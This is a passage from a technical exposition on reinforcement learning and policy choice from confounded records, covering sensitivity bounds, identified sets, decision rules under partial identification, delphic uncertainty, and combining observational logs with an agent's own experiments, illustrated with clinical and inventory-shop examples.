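α × (average of all outcomes) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes)

With Γ = 2, the second average covers the worst third of outcomes. In the diabetes charts, 20 of every 100 treated patients failed, so the worst third contains 20 failures and about 13 successes, a success rate of 40%. The formula gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, as in the table. As Γ grows, α approaches P(x | s) and the second average approaches the single worst outcome. In the limit, the formula becomes the lower-bound version of the causal Bellman equation.

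To find the worst third of outcomes, the method must first estimate the cut-off below which they lie, and that estimate will be imprecise in a problem with many variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use a loss function that ensures small errors in the cut-off have almost no effect on the final answer. Moving the cut-off slightly adds or removes only outcomes close to it, and their formula for the tail average cancels that change to a first approximation.

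They prove bounds on how many records the method needs, test it in simulations and illustrate it with records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. This illustration can show that the calculation is feasible, but not that the resulting range contains the policy's true value, because nobody knows the value of an untried policy in that hospital.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method requires the recorded states to be Markov, which the analyst can test. If earlier states help to predict the next one, adding them to the state may solve the problem. If the states still fail the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using the method and recommend investing in better measurement or a model with hidden states. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because inferring a memoryless confounder from Markov records requires assumptions such as faithfulness.

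Kausik and colleagues compare two ways of bounding a policy's value from below. The first uses the worst-case behaviour policy at each step separately. The second uses the worst-case transition function and requires it to be the same at every step, so a drug's effects can't differ between March and April. The second bound is never looser than the first and was tighter in some of their gridworld tests, but it requires the true dynamics to be constant.

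As a shortcut, they also took the ordinary estimate and subtracted the largest error that theory allows for the given Γ and horizon. This bound was of a different order of magnitude from the one found by searching, because a general theorem has to cover the worst possible data set, while the search uses the data at hand.

### Confidence intervals and identified sets

An identified set and a confidence interval are both ranges, and a report that gives only one of them can easily mislead. The identified set describes the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, while the confidence interval describes the extra uncertainty from a finite sample.

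Suppose an analyst has 10,000 diabetes charts and assumes Γ = 2. The textbook 95% interval for treating everyone, which ignores confounding, is 79% to 81%. The estimated identified set is 70% to 85%, and adding a 95% margin for sampling error at each end gives about 68% to 86%.

The true rate is 65%, which is outside even the widest of these ranges because the analyst assumed too little confounding. That range's 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error and holds only if the assumed Γ is at least as large as the true value.

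The data support the midpoint of an identified set no better than any other value in the set, unlike the centre of many confidence intervals. The log is as consistent with 71% or 84% as it is with 77.5%. Analysts who report the midpoint as a best estimate have added an unstated prior belief.

### Nobody knows Γ

The usual objection to sensitivity models is that analysts can't determine Γ from the log, just as they can't use the log to tell the original shop from its unconfounded twin. Choosing Γ by judgement may therefore seem to replace one untestable assumption with another.

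If Γ is too small, the bounds can exclude the true value. In the inventory shop, the manager's order depends on the error in a fixed way, so knowing the error would change the odds of an order to zero or infinity, and no finite Γ is large enough. An analyst who made the seemingly cautious assumption that Γ = 5 would conclude that no policy could be worth more than 4.6, although the best one is worth 8.2. The same problem arises in any hospital with a firm rule, such as never giving a certain drug to patients with impaired kidneys, if the log omits the variable that triggers the rule.

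One way to choose Γ is to compare the hidden variable with recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of treatments to prevent lung cancer, where an unrecorded variable is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. The analyst hides a recorded variable and measures how far it shifts the odds of treatment. Suppose doctors give the diabetes drug to half of all patients, but to 60% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. Age then shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. If the analyst believes that no hidden variable matters more than age, Γ = 1.5 is a reasonable limit.

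Such a comparison is better than a guess, but it can make the bounds too narrow or too wide. Kidney function shifts the odds by a factor of 4 in this example, so an analyst who used age as the benchmark would badly underestimate the confounding. Several hidden variables can also act together, and two that each shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 may jointly shift them by about 2.25. The bounds can be too wide because Γ measures only a hidden variable's influence on the action, and the bounds allow for the worst possible influence on the outcome. A variable that strongly affects which drug a doctor prescribes but hardly affects the patient's health would make the range much wider than necessary.

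The comparison is most convincing when the people who designed the records deliberately included everything they thought important, and least convincing for data collected for another purpose, such as insurance claims, which may contain only the variables needed for billing.

Another reply is that the analyst can report the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes instead of choosing one. In the table for the diabetes drug, the lowest possible success rate with the drug is above the highest possible rate without it when Γ is below 3. At Γ = 3, both bounds are 60%. This corresponds to a model in which the drug does nothing and 60% of patients would reach their target anyway. If doctors treat two-thirds of those patients and a quarter of the rest, the charts will show success rates of 80% with the drug and 40% without it.

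A reader can now ask a doctor whether something missing from the charts could cut the odds of treatment to a third. In this example the answer is yes, because impaired kidneys cut them to a quarter. The analysis therefore can't be used to conclude that the drug works, even though the drug does raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. A low threshold shows only that confounding could explain a result.

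Reporting a threshold is more defensible than choosing a single Γ because it separates the calculation from the judgement of how much confounding is plausible. It also shows how loose a method's bounds are. In the sepsis study, the simpler bound implied that a hidden variable shifting the odds by a factor of 1.75 could overturn the comparison between the antibiotic policies. The better bound raised that threshold to 5.6 for the same patients and treatments. A doctor might readily believe in a hidden variable of the first strength but doubt one of the second.

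## Choosing a policy when the dynamics are not identified

Given bounds on each policy's value, the learner should choose the policy whose lowest possible value is above every other policy's highest, if there is one. Otherwise, the choice depends on how the learner weighs the possibilities that the log can't rule out. Statisticians have been proposing rules for this since the 1950s, and in the inventory shop these rules lead to opposite choices.

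### Three decision rules in the inventory shop

Suppose the shop's owner is considering two policies. Matching means ordering only when the inventory is full, so the action equals the state (x = s). Mismatching means ordering only when the inventory is empty (x ≠ s). The log bounds the value of matching between 0.1 and 9.1 and the value of mismatching between 0.9 and 1.9. Any pair of values from these two ranges is possible.

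Maximin chooses the policy with the best worst case. Since 0.9 is more than 0.1, it chooses mismatching, which is actually worth 1.8.

Minimax regret looks at what a mistake would cost. A policy's regret in a given model is the value of the best available policy in that model minus the policy's own value. If the owner chooses matching, the regret is at most 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If the owner chooses mismatching, it could be as much as 9.1 − 0.9 = 8.2. The rule therefore chooses matching, which is actually worth 8.2. (These two regrets equal the policies' true values by coincidence.)

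The third rule maximises expected value under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible models. Let q be the chance that departing from the manager's order on a given day would have made a profit. Matching departs from the order on 90% of days and is worth 0.1 + 9q, while mismatching departs from it on 10% of days and is worth 0.9 + q. The two are equal at q = 0.1, so an owner who expects q to be above 0.1 should choose matching. If all values of q are equally likely, matching has an expected value of 4.6 and mismatching 1.4.

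Matching does well in the original shop because q is 0.9 there. But suppose the hidden variable U₁ is a tip about the day's trade instead of an operating error, and any order that ignores the tip makes no profit. The log would be the same, but q would be zero and matching would be the worse choice. The table compares the options in this shop, the original shop and the original's unconfounded twin. The options include keeping the manager, whose value of 1 is identifiable, and choosing randomly between the two policies.

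| Choice | Range from the log | Original shop (q = 0.9) | Twin (q = 0.1) | Shop with tips (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.1 to 9.1 | 8.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mismatching | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Matching with probability 0.82, otherwise mismatching | 0.24 to 7.8 | 7.05 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Keeping the manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the shop would profit from replacing the manager with a learner. That is true of the shop they describe, but an owner couldn't know it from the log alone.

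### Arguments about maximin

Maximin suits decisions in which the worst outcome is intolerable, because it gives the highest guarantee. Its weakness is that only the worst case affects the choice. By choosing mismatching over matching, the owner gives up a possible gain of 8.2 to avoid a possible loss of 1.8. If the owner can also keep the manager, the maximin choice is to keep the manager, because a certain 1 is better than a worst case of 0.9.

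Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more extreme result for a policymaker who must fix a decision rule before seeing the data. Under a mild condition, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin rule, because the policymaker must guard against every possible data distribution, including those in which the new policy is harmful. A learner that uses its log to narrow the set of models before applying maximin still bases its choice only on the lowest value in each policy's range.

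A weaker standard rejects only rules that some other rule beats or equals in every model. When the effect of the new policy is identifiable and the estimate has normally distributed errors, this standard leaves only rules that adopt the policy when the estimate is above some cut-off. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification it rejects no rules, not even one that ignores the data. If two models generate the same distribution of data but have different best actions, a rule that does at least as well as another in both models must adopt the new policy at least as often as the other rule in one model and at most as often in the other. Since the data distribution is the same in both models, the two rules must adopt the policy equally often. Applying this argument across a region of data distributions shows that the two rules must be identical.

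### Regret and randomised choices

The owner can reduce the worst-case regret below 1.8 by randomising. If the probability of matching is p, the expected regret is at most 1.8p when mismatching is better and 8.2(1 − p) when matching is better. These are equal at p = 0.82, where both are about 1.48. In general the probability is

upper / (upper − lower)

where upper and lower are the ends of the range for the difference in value, here 8.2 and −1.8. Montiel Olea and colleagues credit this formula to Manski. It applies when the range includes zero, and an owner with 100 identical shops could follow it by matching in 82 of them.

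Randomising protects against a bad worst case because no single model makes both policies a mistake. With a small sample, noise in the data already makes the choice partly random, so the rule may not need to add more. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that the minimax-regret rule randomises when the identified set is large relative to sampling noise, but not when it is small. Because more data reduces that noise, it can lead to more deliberate randomisation. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, a government has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. If the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the optimal rule randomises for some results.

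Regret takes both kinds of mistake into account. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) notes that Hayashi (2008) derived regret aversion from axioms about preferences. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for wrong decisions.

But the worst case may be an implausible model, a common criticism that Opocher repeats. In the shop, the 0.82 comes from two extreme models. In one, departures from the manager's order that produce a match always yield a reward, and those that produce a mismatch never do. In the other, the reverse is true. Opocher suggests restricting the worst case to distributions that remain possible given the data. This helps when the data rule out the extremes, but in the shop both fit the log perfectly.

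The answer can also depend on options the learner doesn't choose. If the shop starts with a full inventory, adding "never order" to the list raises the worst-case regret of matching from 1.8 to more than 7. In the model that produces this regret, ordering when full keeps the shop full and unprofitable, but without orders it soon empties and becomes profitable. Matching still has the smallest worst-case regret of the three policies, but by a much smaller margin.

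Montiel Olea and colleagues find that with finite data there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules when the identified set is large enough, and two of them can recommend different actions for the same data. They also identify which of these rules randomises least often, since policymakers may dislike assigning treatments at random. In the government example, that rule randomises only if the estimated range for the effect includes zero, and even then not always.

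### Choosing by a prior

The Bayesian rule usefully requires the owner to state the relevant belief, here the expected value of q. The owner can then ask questions about it, such as whether the manager ever explains an unusual order. The rule also gives little weight to far-fetched models, which can determine the answer under the other two rules.

The disadvantage is that the owner can't use the log to correct a mistaken prior belief. An owner who thinks the manager blunders will choose matching, while one who thinks the manager gets tips will keep the manager. A prior chosen for convenience may therefore determine the choice without anyone noticing. For example, a uniform prior puts the expected value of q at 50%, well above the 10% at which the choice changes, even though it looks neutral.

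### Improving on an existing policy

Hospitals usually have a standard of care and want to know whether to change it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over such a baseline. The baseline is a rule based on recorded variables, such as "treat nobody", so its value may not be identifiable either. They therefore bound the difference in value between the candidate policy and the baseline, using the sensitivity parameter Γ to limit how strong the confounding is assumed to be.

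In the diabetes example with Γ = 2, the success rate is at least 70% if everyone gets the drug and at most 55% if nobody does. If the baseline is to treat nobody, treating everyone is at least 15 percentage points better, and the method recommends it. With the correct value, Γ = 4, the success rate could be as low as 50% if everyone is treated and as high as 62.5% if nobody is. Treating everyone could then lower the success rate by 12.5 points, so the method keeps the baseline, even though the drug would raise the rate by 10 points.

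If the baseline is to treat everyone, the method keeps that too. Two clinics with the same log and the same Γ but opposite baselines would therefore follow opposite policies. Kallus and Zhou point out that this doesn't happen when values are identifiable, because changing the baseline then shifts every policy's score by the same amount. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same behaviour by patient type: when any rule is allowed, the best one keeps the baseline decision for every type whose possible treatment effects include zero.

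If the assumed Γ is large enough and the baseline is one of the candidate policies, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee does not require identifying any effect. With sharper bounds, the method keeps the baseline unnecessarily in fewer cases. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends the approach with such bounds and reports that its estimator performed best in simulations as confounding increased.

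Hormone replacement therapy shows why a hospital might want such a guarantee. The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but the researchers had to stop the hormone arm of the trial early because the disease was dangerously common among the women in it. Kallus and Zhou built a partly simulated case study from the data of both studies. With realistic confounding, ordinary policy learning from the observational data caused harm, while their method improved on the baseline for a variety of possible treatment effects.

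The guarantee depends on the assumed Γ. Without an assumption of this kind, a single log is never enough to guarantee that another policy is better than the behaviour policy, because every departure from the recorded actions might turn out badly. An owner who demands a guarantee will therefore keep the manager and earn 1, when matching would earn 8.2. This caution is easiest to defend when the existing decision-makers seem to know something useful, or when a new treatment could do irreversible damage. But patients who miss a good treatment are also harmed, and the baseline rule doesn't count that harm as a loss.

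### Why standard pessimism doesn't help

Offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed log, has its own form of caution, called pessimism. Conservative Q-learning, a popular example, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of all actions and raises those of the recorded ones, so that actions rare in the log end up with lower values. This prevents the learner from choosing an action merely because the log has too few records to show that the action is bad.

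Confounding can mislead a learner even about actions that appear many times in the records. In the clinic where the physicians prescribed by age, 95% confidence limits from 10,000 patients would put the recovery rate above 0.24 for treatment 1 and below 0.002 for treatment 0. A pessimistic learner that relies on these limits will prescribe treatment 1 to everybody, although twice as many patients would recover if everybody received treatment 0.

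Maximin would also choose treatment 1, because the bounds are 0.2 to 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0 to 0.8 for treatment 0. But those bounds would show an analyst that treatment 0 might be much better, whereas the pessimistic learner does not account for that possibility. Bruns-Smith and Zhou explain that standard pessimism guards against statistical uncertainty, while their method's caution comes from how much confounding the analyst considers possible.

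Pessimism gives some incidental protection against confounding. A pessimistic learner favors common actions, for which the bounds are narrowest, so it avoids the largest possible errors. However, the size of its penalty does not depend on how strong the confounding might be.

### Delphic uncertainty

Pace and colleagues try to make the penalty depend on confounding. They define a compatible world as a complete model, including a hidden variable and a behaviour policy that may respond to it, that generates the recorded trajectory distribution. Let w be a compatible world and Q the estimated value of an action. With a probability distribution over worlds, the variance of Q splits into two parts:

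Var(Q) = E_w[ Var(Q | w) ] + Var_w( E[Q | w] )

The first part is the average uncertainty within a world, due to random outcomes and limited data. The second is the disagreement between worlds, which Pace and colleagues call delphic uncertainty. This disagreement can remain even if the environment is deterministic and the data are unlimited.

For example, matching is worth 8.2 in the original shop and 1 in its twin, so its variance is 12.96 if the two shops are equally probable. Mismatching is worth 1.8 or 1, so its variance is 0.16.

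Pace and colleagues estimate this quantity by training several neural network models on the same log. Each model infers a hidden variable from a trajectory and uses it to predict the recorded actions and their value. The models differ in the hidden variable's dimension and assumed distribution. The researchers' algorithm then follows conservative Q-learning but subtracts a penalty from each value estimate, equal to the variance between models times a weight λ.

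The penalty makes the learner avoid actions on which the models disagree, but it doesn't correct the confounded estimates. In the shop, the recorded data give both policies a value of 1. Any penalty based on the two variances above would favour mismatching, which is the worse policy in the original shop and no better in the twin.

Pace and colleagues tested the algorithm on a sepsis simulator with each patient's diabetes status hidden, and on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern. For the hospital data, they removed up to 14 recorded variables, such as age and diagnosis, then restored them to estimate how good the learned policies were. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals. Their Γ is a ratio of probabilities, not odds, so it isn't comparable with the values above.

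| Method | Sepsis simulator, Γ = 46 | Hospital data, 14 variables hidden (Γ about 200) | Hospital data, none of them hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphic penalty | 54.9 ± 4.6 | 62.2 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 ± 3.5 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 68.2 ± 0.7 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 38.5 ± 4.5 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 65.4 ± 0.5 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 18.5 ± 2.4 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 62.6 ± 0.8 |

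The gain in the simulator is large, although a learner that could interact with it scored 67.8. As it should, the estimated uncertainty increased with confounding, didn't shrink with more data, and was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulator. The form of the penalty mattered a lot. A version that excluded actions above an uncertainty threshold scored only 24.6.

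The gain on hospital data is under three points with all 14 variables hidden, and it mostly disappears when the hidden variables have little influence on treatment. These scores are estimated from records, so they don't account for anything the doctors saw that was not recorded. Six clinicians also compared recommended treatments for 45 synthetic patient histories. They preferred the delphic policy to imitation when much information was hidden, and the reverse when little was. Their rankings measure what experts find reasonable, which may differ from what would help patients.

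### Can a few models represent the whole identified set?

Pace and colleagues used 10 models for the simulator and 15 for the hospital data, because adding more barely changed the average uncertainty. This doesn't show that the models cover every compatible world. If training always led to models like the twin shop, the estimated uncertainty would be close to zero however many models they trained. They acknowledge that the best way to approximate the set of compatible worlds is an open question.

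Even truly random sampling would miss the extremes in a large problem. Suppose a policy's value is the average of ten unknown quantities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The identified set runs from 0 to 1, but the policy's values in ten randomly drawn worlds would span only about 28% of that range on average.

A finite set of models can cover the range if the learner looks for the extremes. In the shop, two models give both ends of the range for matching, one in which departing from the manager's order always helps and one in which it never does. Methods that compute bounds search for such extremes, but Pace and colleagues object that the bounds are often wide and hard to apply to problems with many variables. They also argue that their approach needs less expert judgement than choosing Γ. The expert does have fewer questions to answer, but the choice of network and prior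 determines which kinds of confounding the learner considers, and a doctor would find that choice much harder to check than a value of Γ.

### Keeping the policy or paying for an experiment

A learner can also abstain, which usually leaves the existing policy in place. If there is no existing policy to keep, for example because a manager has resigned or a hospital faces a new disease, somebody has to choose among policies whose effects are uncertain.

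The owner's other option is to get better evidence. Suppose the owner could buy a perfect experiment that revealed the value of both matching and mismatching. The amount worth paying for it would differ greatly under the three rules.

- Under maximin, the owner would pay nothing. In the worst case the experiment shows that the manager should stay, and the owner has wasted the fee.
- Under minimax regret, the owner would pay up to 1.48. That is the worst-case regret of the best randomised choice, and after a perfect experiment the only regret would be the fee.
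- A Bayesian owner's price depends on the prior. Suppose the owner considers only the original shop and the shop with tips. At even odds, matching has an expected value of 4.15, and knowing the truth first would raise this to 4.6, so the experiment is worth 0.45. At odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the shop with tips, all the options have an expected value of 1 and the experiment is worth 0.8. It is worth nothing to an owner who is already certain.

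A real experiment would be less informative, but here it would also be cheap. Compared with keeping the manager, a day of matching loses at most 0.09 in expected profit and could gain as much as 0.81. The owner can stop at any time, so a short trial makes sense unless the prior is strongly against matching. A hospital, however, may be unable to reverse the harm from a day's treatment, and Kallus and Zhou hold that a treatment with a risk of toxicity needs strong evidence before use. The hospital may do better to start by recording what the doctors respond to, which puts no patient at additional risk.

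## Combining confounded records with an agent's own experiments

By trying a new ordering rule for a few weeks, the shop's owner can learn things that decades of the manager's records don't reveal. During the trial, the owner's rule sets the orders, so the operating error no longer influences them. But trials cost money and sometimes harm people, so it helps to use the existing records too, if the learner can avoid their bias.

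### Why acting identifies what watching does not

Bareinboim and colleagues state as a lemma that if a learner chooses its actions by a policy that depends only on recorded states, the data it generates satisfy the no-unobserved-confounding assumption, even if earlier records do not. For example, suppose the learner takes over the two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence and picks treatments using the patient's recorded condition and a random number. A hidden trait of the patient may still affect abstinence, but it doesn't affect the choice of treatment.

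Standard estimators therefore work on the learner's own data. The learner can also use its experience with one policy to evaluate another, if it sometimes took the actions the other policy would take.

The lemma no longer applies if someone else can change the learner's action. For example, if nurses override the learner's choice for patients who look frail, and the log contains only the treatment each patient received, frailty is a confounder again, even though the learner nominally made every decision.

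The two environments with identical logs show how much evidence a single action can provide. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 in the favourable environment and 0.25 in the unfavourable one. Suppose the learner takes action 1 repeatedly and reaches state 1 on n₁ trials and state 2 on n₂ trials. The ratio of the probabilities of these results in the two environments is

(0.75 / 0.25)^n₁ × (0.25 / 0.75)^n₂ = 3^(n₁ − n₂)

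The logarithm of this likelihood ratio adds up from trial to trial. In the favourable environment, each trial adds an average of

0.75 log 3 − 0.25 log 3 = 0.5 log 3 ≈ 0.55

Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to log 100 ≈ 4.6, and 4.6 / 0.55 is about 8.4, so the expected evidence reaches that level after eight or nine trials. The calculation for the unfavourable environment is the same with the sign reversed. Individual runs vary, but a learner that stops once the ratio passes 100 to 1 in either direction needs five more of one outcome than of the other, which takes about 10 trials on average.

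The same calculation gives zero for the records, because every entry is equally probable in the two environments and so adds log 1 = 0.

Trials are less informative when the environments are more alike. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, each trial adds an average of 0.0008 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio, and the learner needs about 5,800 trials to expect evidence of 100 to 1. Mistaking one environment for the other also loses less reward when the difference is this small.

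A learner that can act can also choose its experiments. In the earlier example with a hidden switch, almost no recorded trajectory followed the target policy for all 100 steps, but a learner that runs that policy observes its full value of 100 on the first attempt.

### How a warm start goes wrong

The simplest way to experiment is to run a randomised trial and then commit to the treatment that did better. The trial's length is hard to choose because a longer trial gives more patients the worse treatment, but a shorter one is more likely to pick the worse treatment for everyone afterwards. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated the clinic where physicians prescribed by age, with 5,000 patients and true recovery rates of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1. Among five trial lengths from 100 to 900 patients, 500 worked best. Half the patients in that trial get the worse treatment, which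 means about 25 fewer recoveries than if all 500 had received treatment 0.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm avoids having to fix a length in advance. For each action x, it computes an optimistic estimate

UCB(x) = average reward so far + √(2 log t / N(x))

where t is the number of rounds so far and N(x) is the number of times the learner has tried x. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. An action gets more trials if it has done well or if the learner has rarely tried it.

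Counting the old records as trials gives this algorithm a warm start. If the records are free of confounding, this works well, and the learner may need hardly any trials of its own. In the clinic, where the records are confounded, it fails badly. With 5,000 records, the learner starts with about 1,000 patients on treatment 0, none of whom recovered, and 4,000 on treatment 1, of whom 37.5% recovered. It therefore chooses treatment 1 first, and its bonus for treatment 0 is small because it already has so many records of that treatment.

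In the simulation by Bareinboim and colleagues, the bias persisted throughout the 10,000 patients of the online phase. Under the formula, the learner will try treatment 0 only when that treatment's bonus exceeds about 0.3, which with 1,000 records requires t to exceed 10¹⁹. With a tenth as many records in the same proportions, the learner would first try treatment 0 after about 2,000 patients. A larger log makes the bias last longer here because the algorithm treats the number of records as a measure of certainty about the effects of its own actions.

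The learner can detect the problem by comparing its own results with the records separately for each treatment. But in this example it chooses only treatment 1, so it may discover that the recorded 37.5% was too high without learning that treatment 0 is better.

### Clipping optimistic estimates

A safer use of the records is to compute the assumption-free bounds for each action and apply them to the optimistic estimates. Zhang and Bareinboim proposed this for bandits, which are problems with a single decision repeated many times, in 2017. If the records place the true average reward for x between l and r, the learner replaces its estimate with

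min{ max{UCB(x), l}, r }

Any estimate above r becomes r, and any estimate below l becomes l.

Suppose that treatment 1 in the clinic is more harmful, so the true recovery rates are 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.1 for treatment 1. The records bound the rate for treatment 0 between 0 and 0.8 and the rate for treatment 1 between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges overlap, so the records alone don't show which treatment is better. But the learner's optimistic estimate for treatment 1 can never exceed 0.3, so it starts with treatment 0. As results come in, its optimistic estimate for treatment 0 falls towards 0.4 and stays above 0.3 unless results are unusually poor. The learner finds the better treatment while giving the worse one to almost no patients. To do this, it needs both the upper bound of 0.3 from the records and the results of its own trials of treatment 0.

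The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, the guarantee for ordinary UCB after T rounds is

regret ≤ 8 log T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ

If the records' upper bound for the worse action is below the true value of the better one, clipping removes the first term. In the clinic with Δ = 0.3 and 10,000 patients, the guaranteed limit on lost recoveries falls from about 247 to 1.3. If the upper bound isn't low enough, the guarantee is the same as without records. With Δ = 0.1, the upper bound for treatment 1 is 0.5, which is above the better treatment's true value of 0.4, and clipping made practically no difference in the simulations. Pooling the records naively did worst in both versions of the clinic.

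These guarantees require correct bounds, because the algorithm follows the bounds whenever they conflict with its own estimates. Suppose the manufacturer has improved treatment 1 since the records were collected, and it now cures 60% of patients. The old records still cap its estimated cure rate at 30%, so the learner will probably never detect the improvement. Bounds estimated from a small log can also be wrong because of sampling error. A cautious designer would add a margin to the bounds and schedule occasional trials of actions they seem to exclude.

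### Sequential problems

With several decisions, the learner must explore whole policies. The version that Bareinboim and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

1. Find all the models whose transition probabilities and rewards are close to the learner's own observations, with a margin for sampling error.
2. Discard the models that violate the bounds from the records.
3. Among the remaining models, find the one in which some policy could achieve the highest value.
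4. Run that policy, add the results to the learner's own data and start again.

The learner can pool its own data from different policies because the effect of the next action, given the recorded history, is the same under all of them. The regret guarantee again grows with log T. The records improve this guarantee if they show that some policies are suboptimal, and they never make it worse.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on the two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence, where the best policy leads to abstinence in 67.6% of patients. In one simulation, the records gave an upper bound of 62.8% for an inferior policy that starts with medication and adds no second treatment. The learner that used the records did much better than one that started without them. In another simulation, the hidden trait influenced the physicians' first decision four times as strongly. The upper bound rose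 to 98.8%, and the two learners performed equally well.

The simulations are more informative than the guarantee in this case. The guarantee's constants are so large that its limit on the loss exceeds the largest possible loss until the learner has treated about half a million patients, unless the bounds exclude every inferior policy.

### Using the bounds to shape rewards

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually can't list all the models that fit their data, so they need another way to use the bounds. One option is potential shaping, which changes the rewards but not which policy is best, and so causes ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. A good potential function Φ speeds up learning by rewarding moves towards promising states, while a poor one may slow it down.

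In 2025, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim proposed using the upper bound from the causal Bellman equation as Φ. Their method was limited to problems with discrete states and few dimensions. In 2026, Juliani and colleagues extended it to simulated robots, using neural networks to approximate the bound. One test used the Hopper robot with its thigh angle hidden from the learner. The table gives the best average score in each case, with standard deviations across training runs.

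| Learner without the thigh angle | Use of the records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm | None | 1,450 ± 1,123 |
| Soft actor-critic with a memory network | None | 2,432 ± 1,067 |
| Soft actor-critic with shaped rewards | Upper bound from the causal Bellman equation | 2,762 ± 836 |
| Soft actor-critic with shaped rewards | Values from conservative Q-learning | 1,096 ± 481 |
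| Soft actor-critic with shaped rewards | A reward function inferred from the demonstrations (T-REX) | 1,344 ± 628 |

With all its sensors, the robot scores around 3,300, so the causal bound recovers much of the loss. The two methods that ignore confounding do slightly worse than using no records. But the scores vary widely, and each method had only five runs, or three for the memory network, so the causal bound's lead over the memory network could easily be due to chance.

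Juliani and colleagues ran 18 tests of this kind on six tasks, hiding different sensor readings. The causal bound had the highest average score in eight tests and the memory network in five. The causal bound scored higher than plain soft actor-critic in 15 tests, though the difference was tiny in several. Its typical advantage, measured by the average of the middle half of the scores, was 9%.

Memory worked best when the robot could infer the missing reading from recent ones. With the Hopper's angular velocities hidden, a network that remembered the angles scored 3,468, compared with 1,442 for the causal bound. On harder robots, such as a simulated four-legged one, the memory network often learned almost nothing. The causal bound helped most when the hidden reading strongly affected later rewards. With all four of the Hopper's angles hidden, no method learned to hop.

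These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling confounding, because an optimistic Φ may encourage useful exploration even when the records are unconfounded. A clearer test would repeat the training with records from agents that lacked the same sensor. If the advantage disappeared, confounding would be the likely explanation.

### Correcting the records before pooling them

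If the records contain enough to remove the bias, the learner can treat them as extra trials. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang) studies records that include variables the learner won't see when it acts. Suppose a teaching hospital's diabetes charts include kidney function, but the learner will work in rural clinics that can't measure it. If half of the rural patients have healthy kidneys, the back-door formula again gives the correct success rate of 65% for treating everyone. The learner can then start from 65% with a small exploration bonus, because the charts already supply much of the information it needs.

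Their algorithm does this at every step of a sequential problem. It assumes that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features and that the confounder is memoryless. The regret is at most of the order of

F × √(d³H³T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and T is the total number of steps the learner takes. The factor F, which they write as Δ_H, depends on how much the learner's own trials add to the corrected records. If the records contain nothing useful, F is only a logarithmic factor, and regret grows with √T as it does for a learner without records. As the amount of useful recorded data increases, F falls towards zero. A second version of the algorithm uses the front-door formula, for records that lack the confounder.

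Wang and colleagues point out that their assumptions are stronger than those behind the bounds. In return, the records reduce regret by the factor F however long the learner runs. Wang and colleagues say that the advantage of Zhang and Bareinboim's sequential method disappears in the long run, but that advantage also lasts when the bounds exclude inferior policies, as in the clinic with Δ = 0.3.

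The choice between the methods depends on how sure the analyst is that the correction works. If adjusting for the recorded variables doesn't remove all the confounding, a small exploration bonus is as dangerous as it was in the naive warm start, because the learner will give too much weight to a biased estimate and be slow to test it.

### One model for both kinds of data

In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that sees less than the agent whose actions were recorded. They do not compute bounds or choose an adjustment formula. In one example, human drivers brake when they see somebody waiting to cross the road, but a robot's camera detects the person only once they step in front of the car. A robot that learned from these recordings might conclude that braking makes people appear and that it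 can avoid hitting anyone by never braking.

The method fits a single model with a hidden state to the records and the learner's own trials. The hidden state evolves and produces observations in the same way in both data sets. Only the rule for choosing actions differs. The other agent's actions in the records may depend on the hidden state, while the learner's actions depend only on what the learner has observed. The fitted model must therefore account for the records through both the environment's dynamics and the other agent's hidden knowledge, and the trials help separate the two.

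A door with two buttons illustrates the method. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The learner is colour-blind, so its best choice is A, which works 60% of the time. The records come from someone who sees the colours but makes mistakes, pressing A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% of the time when it is green.

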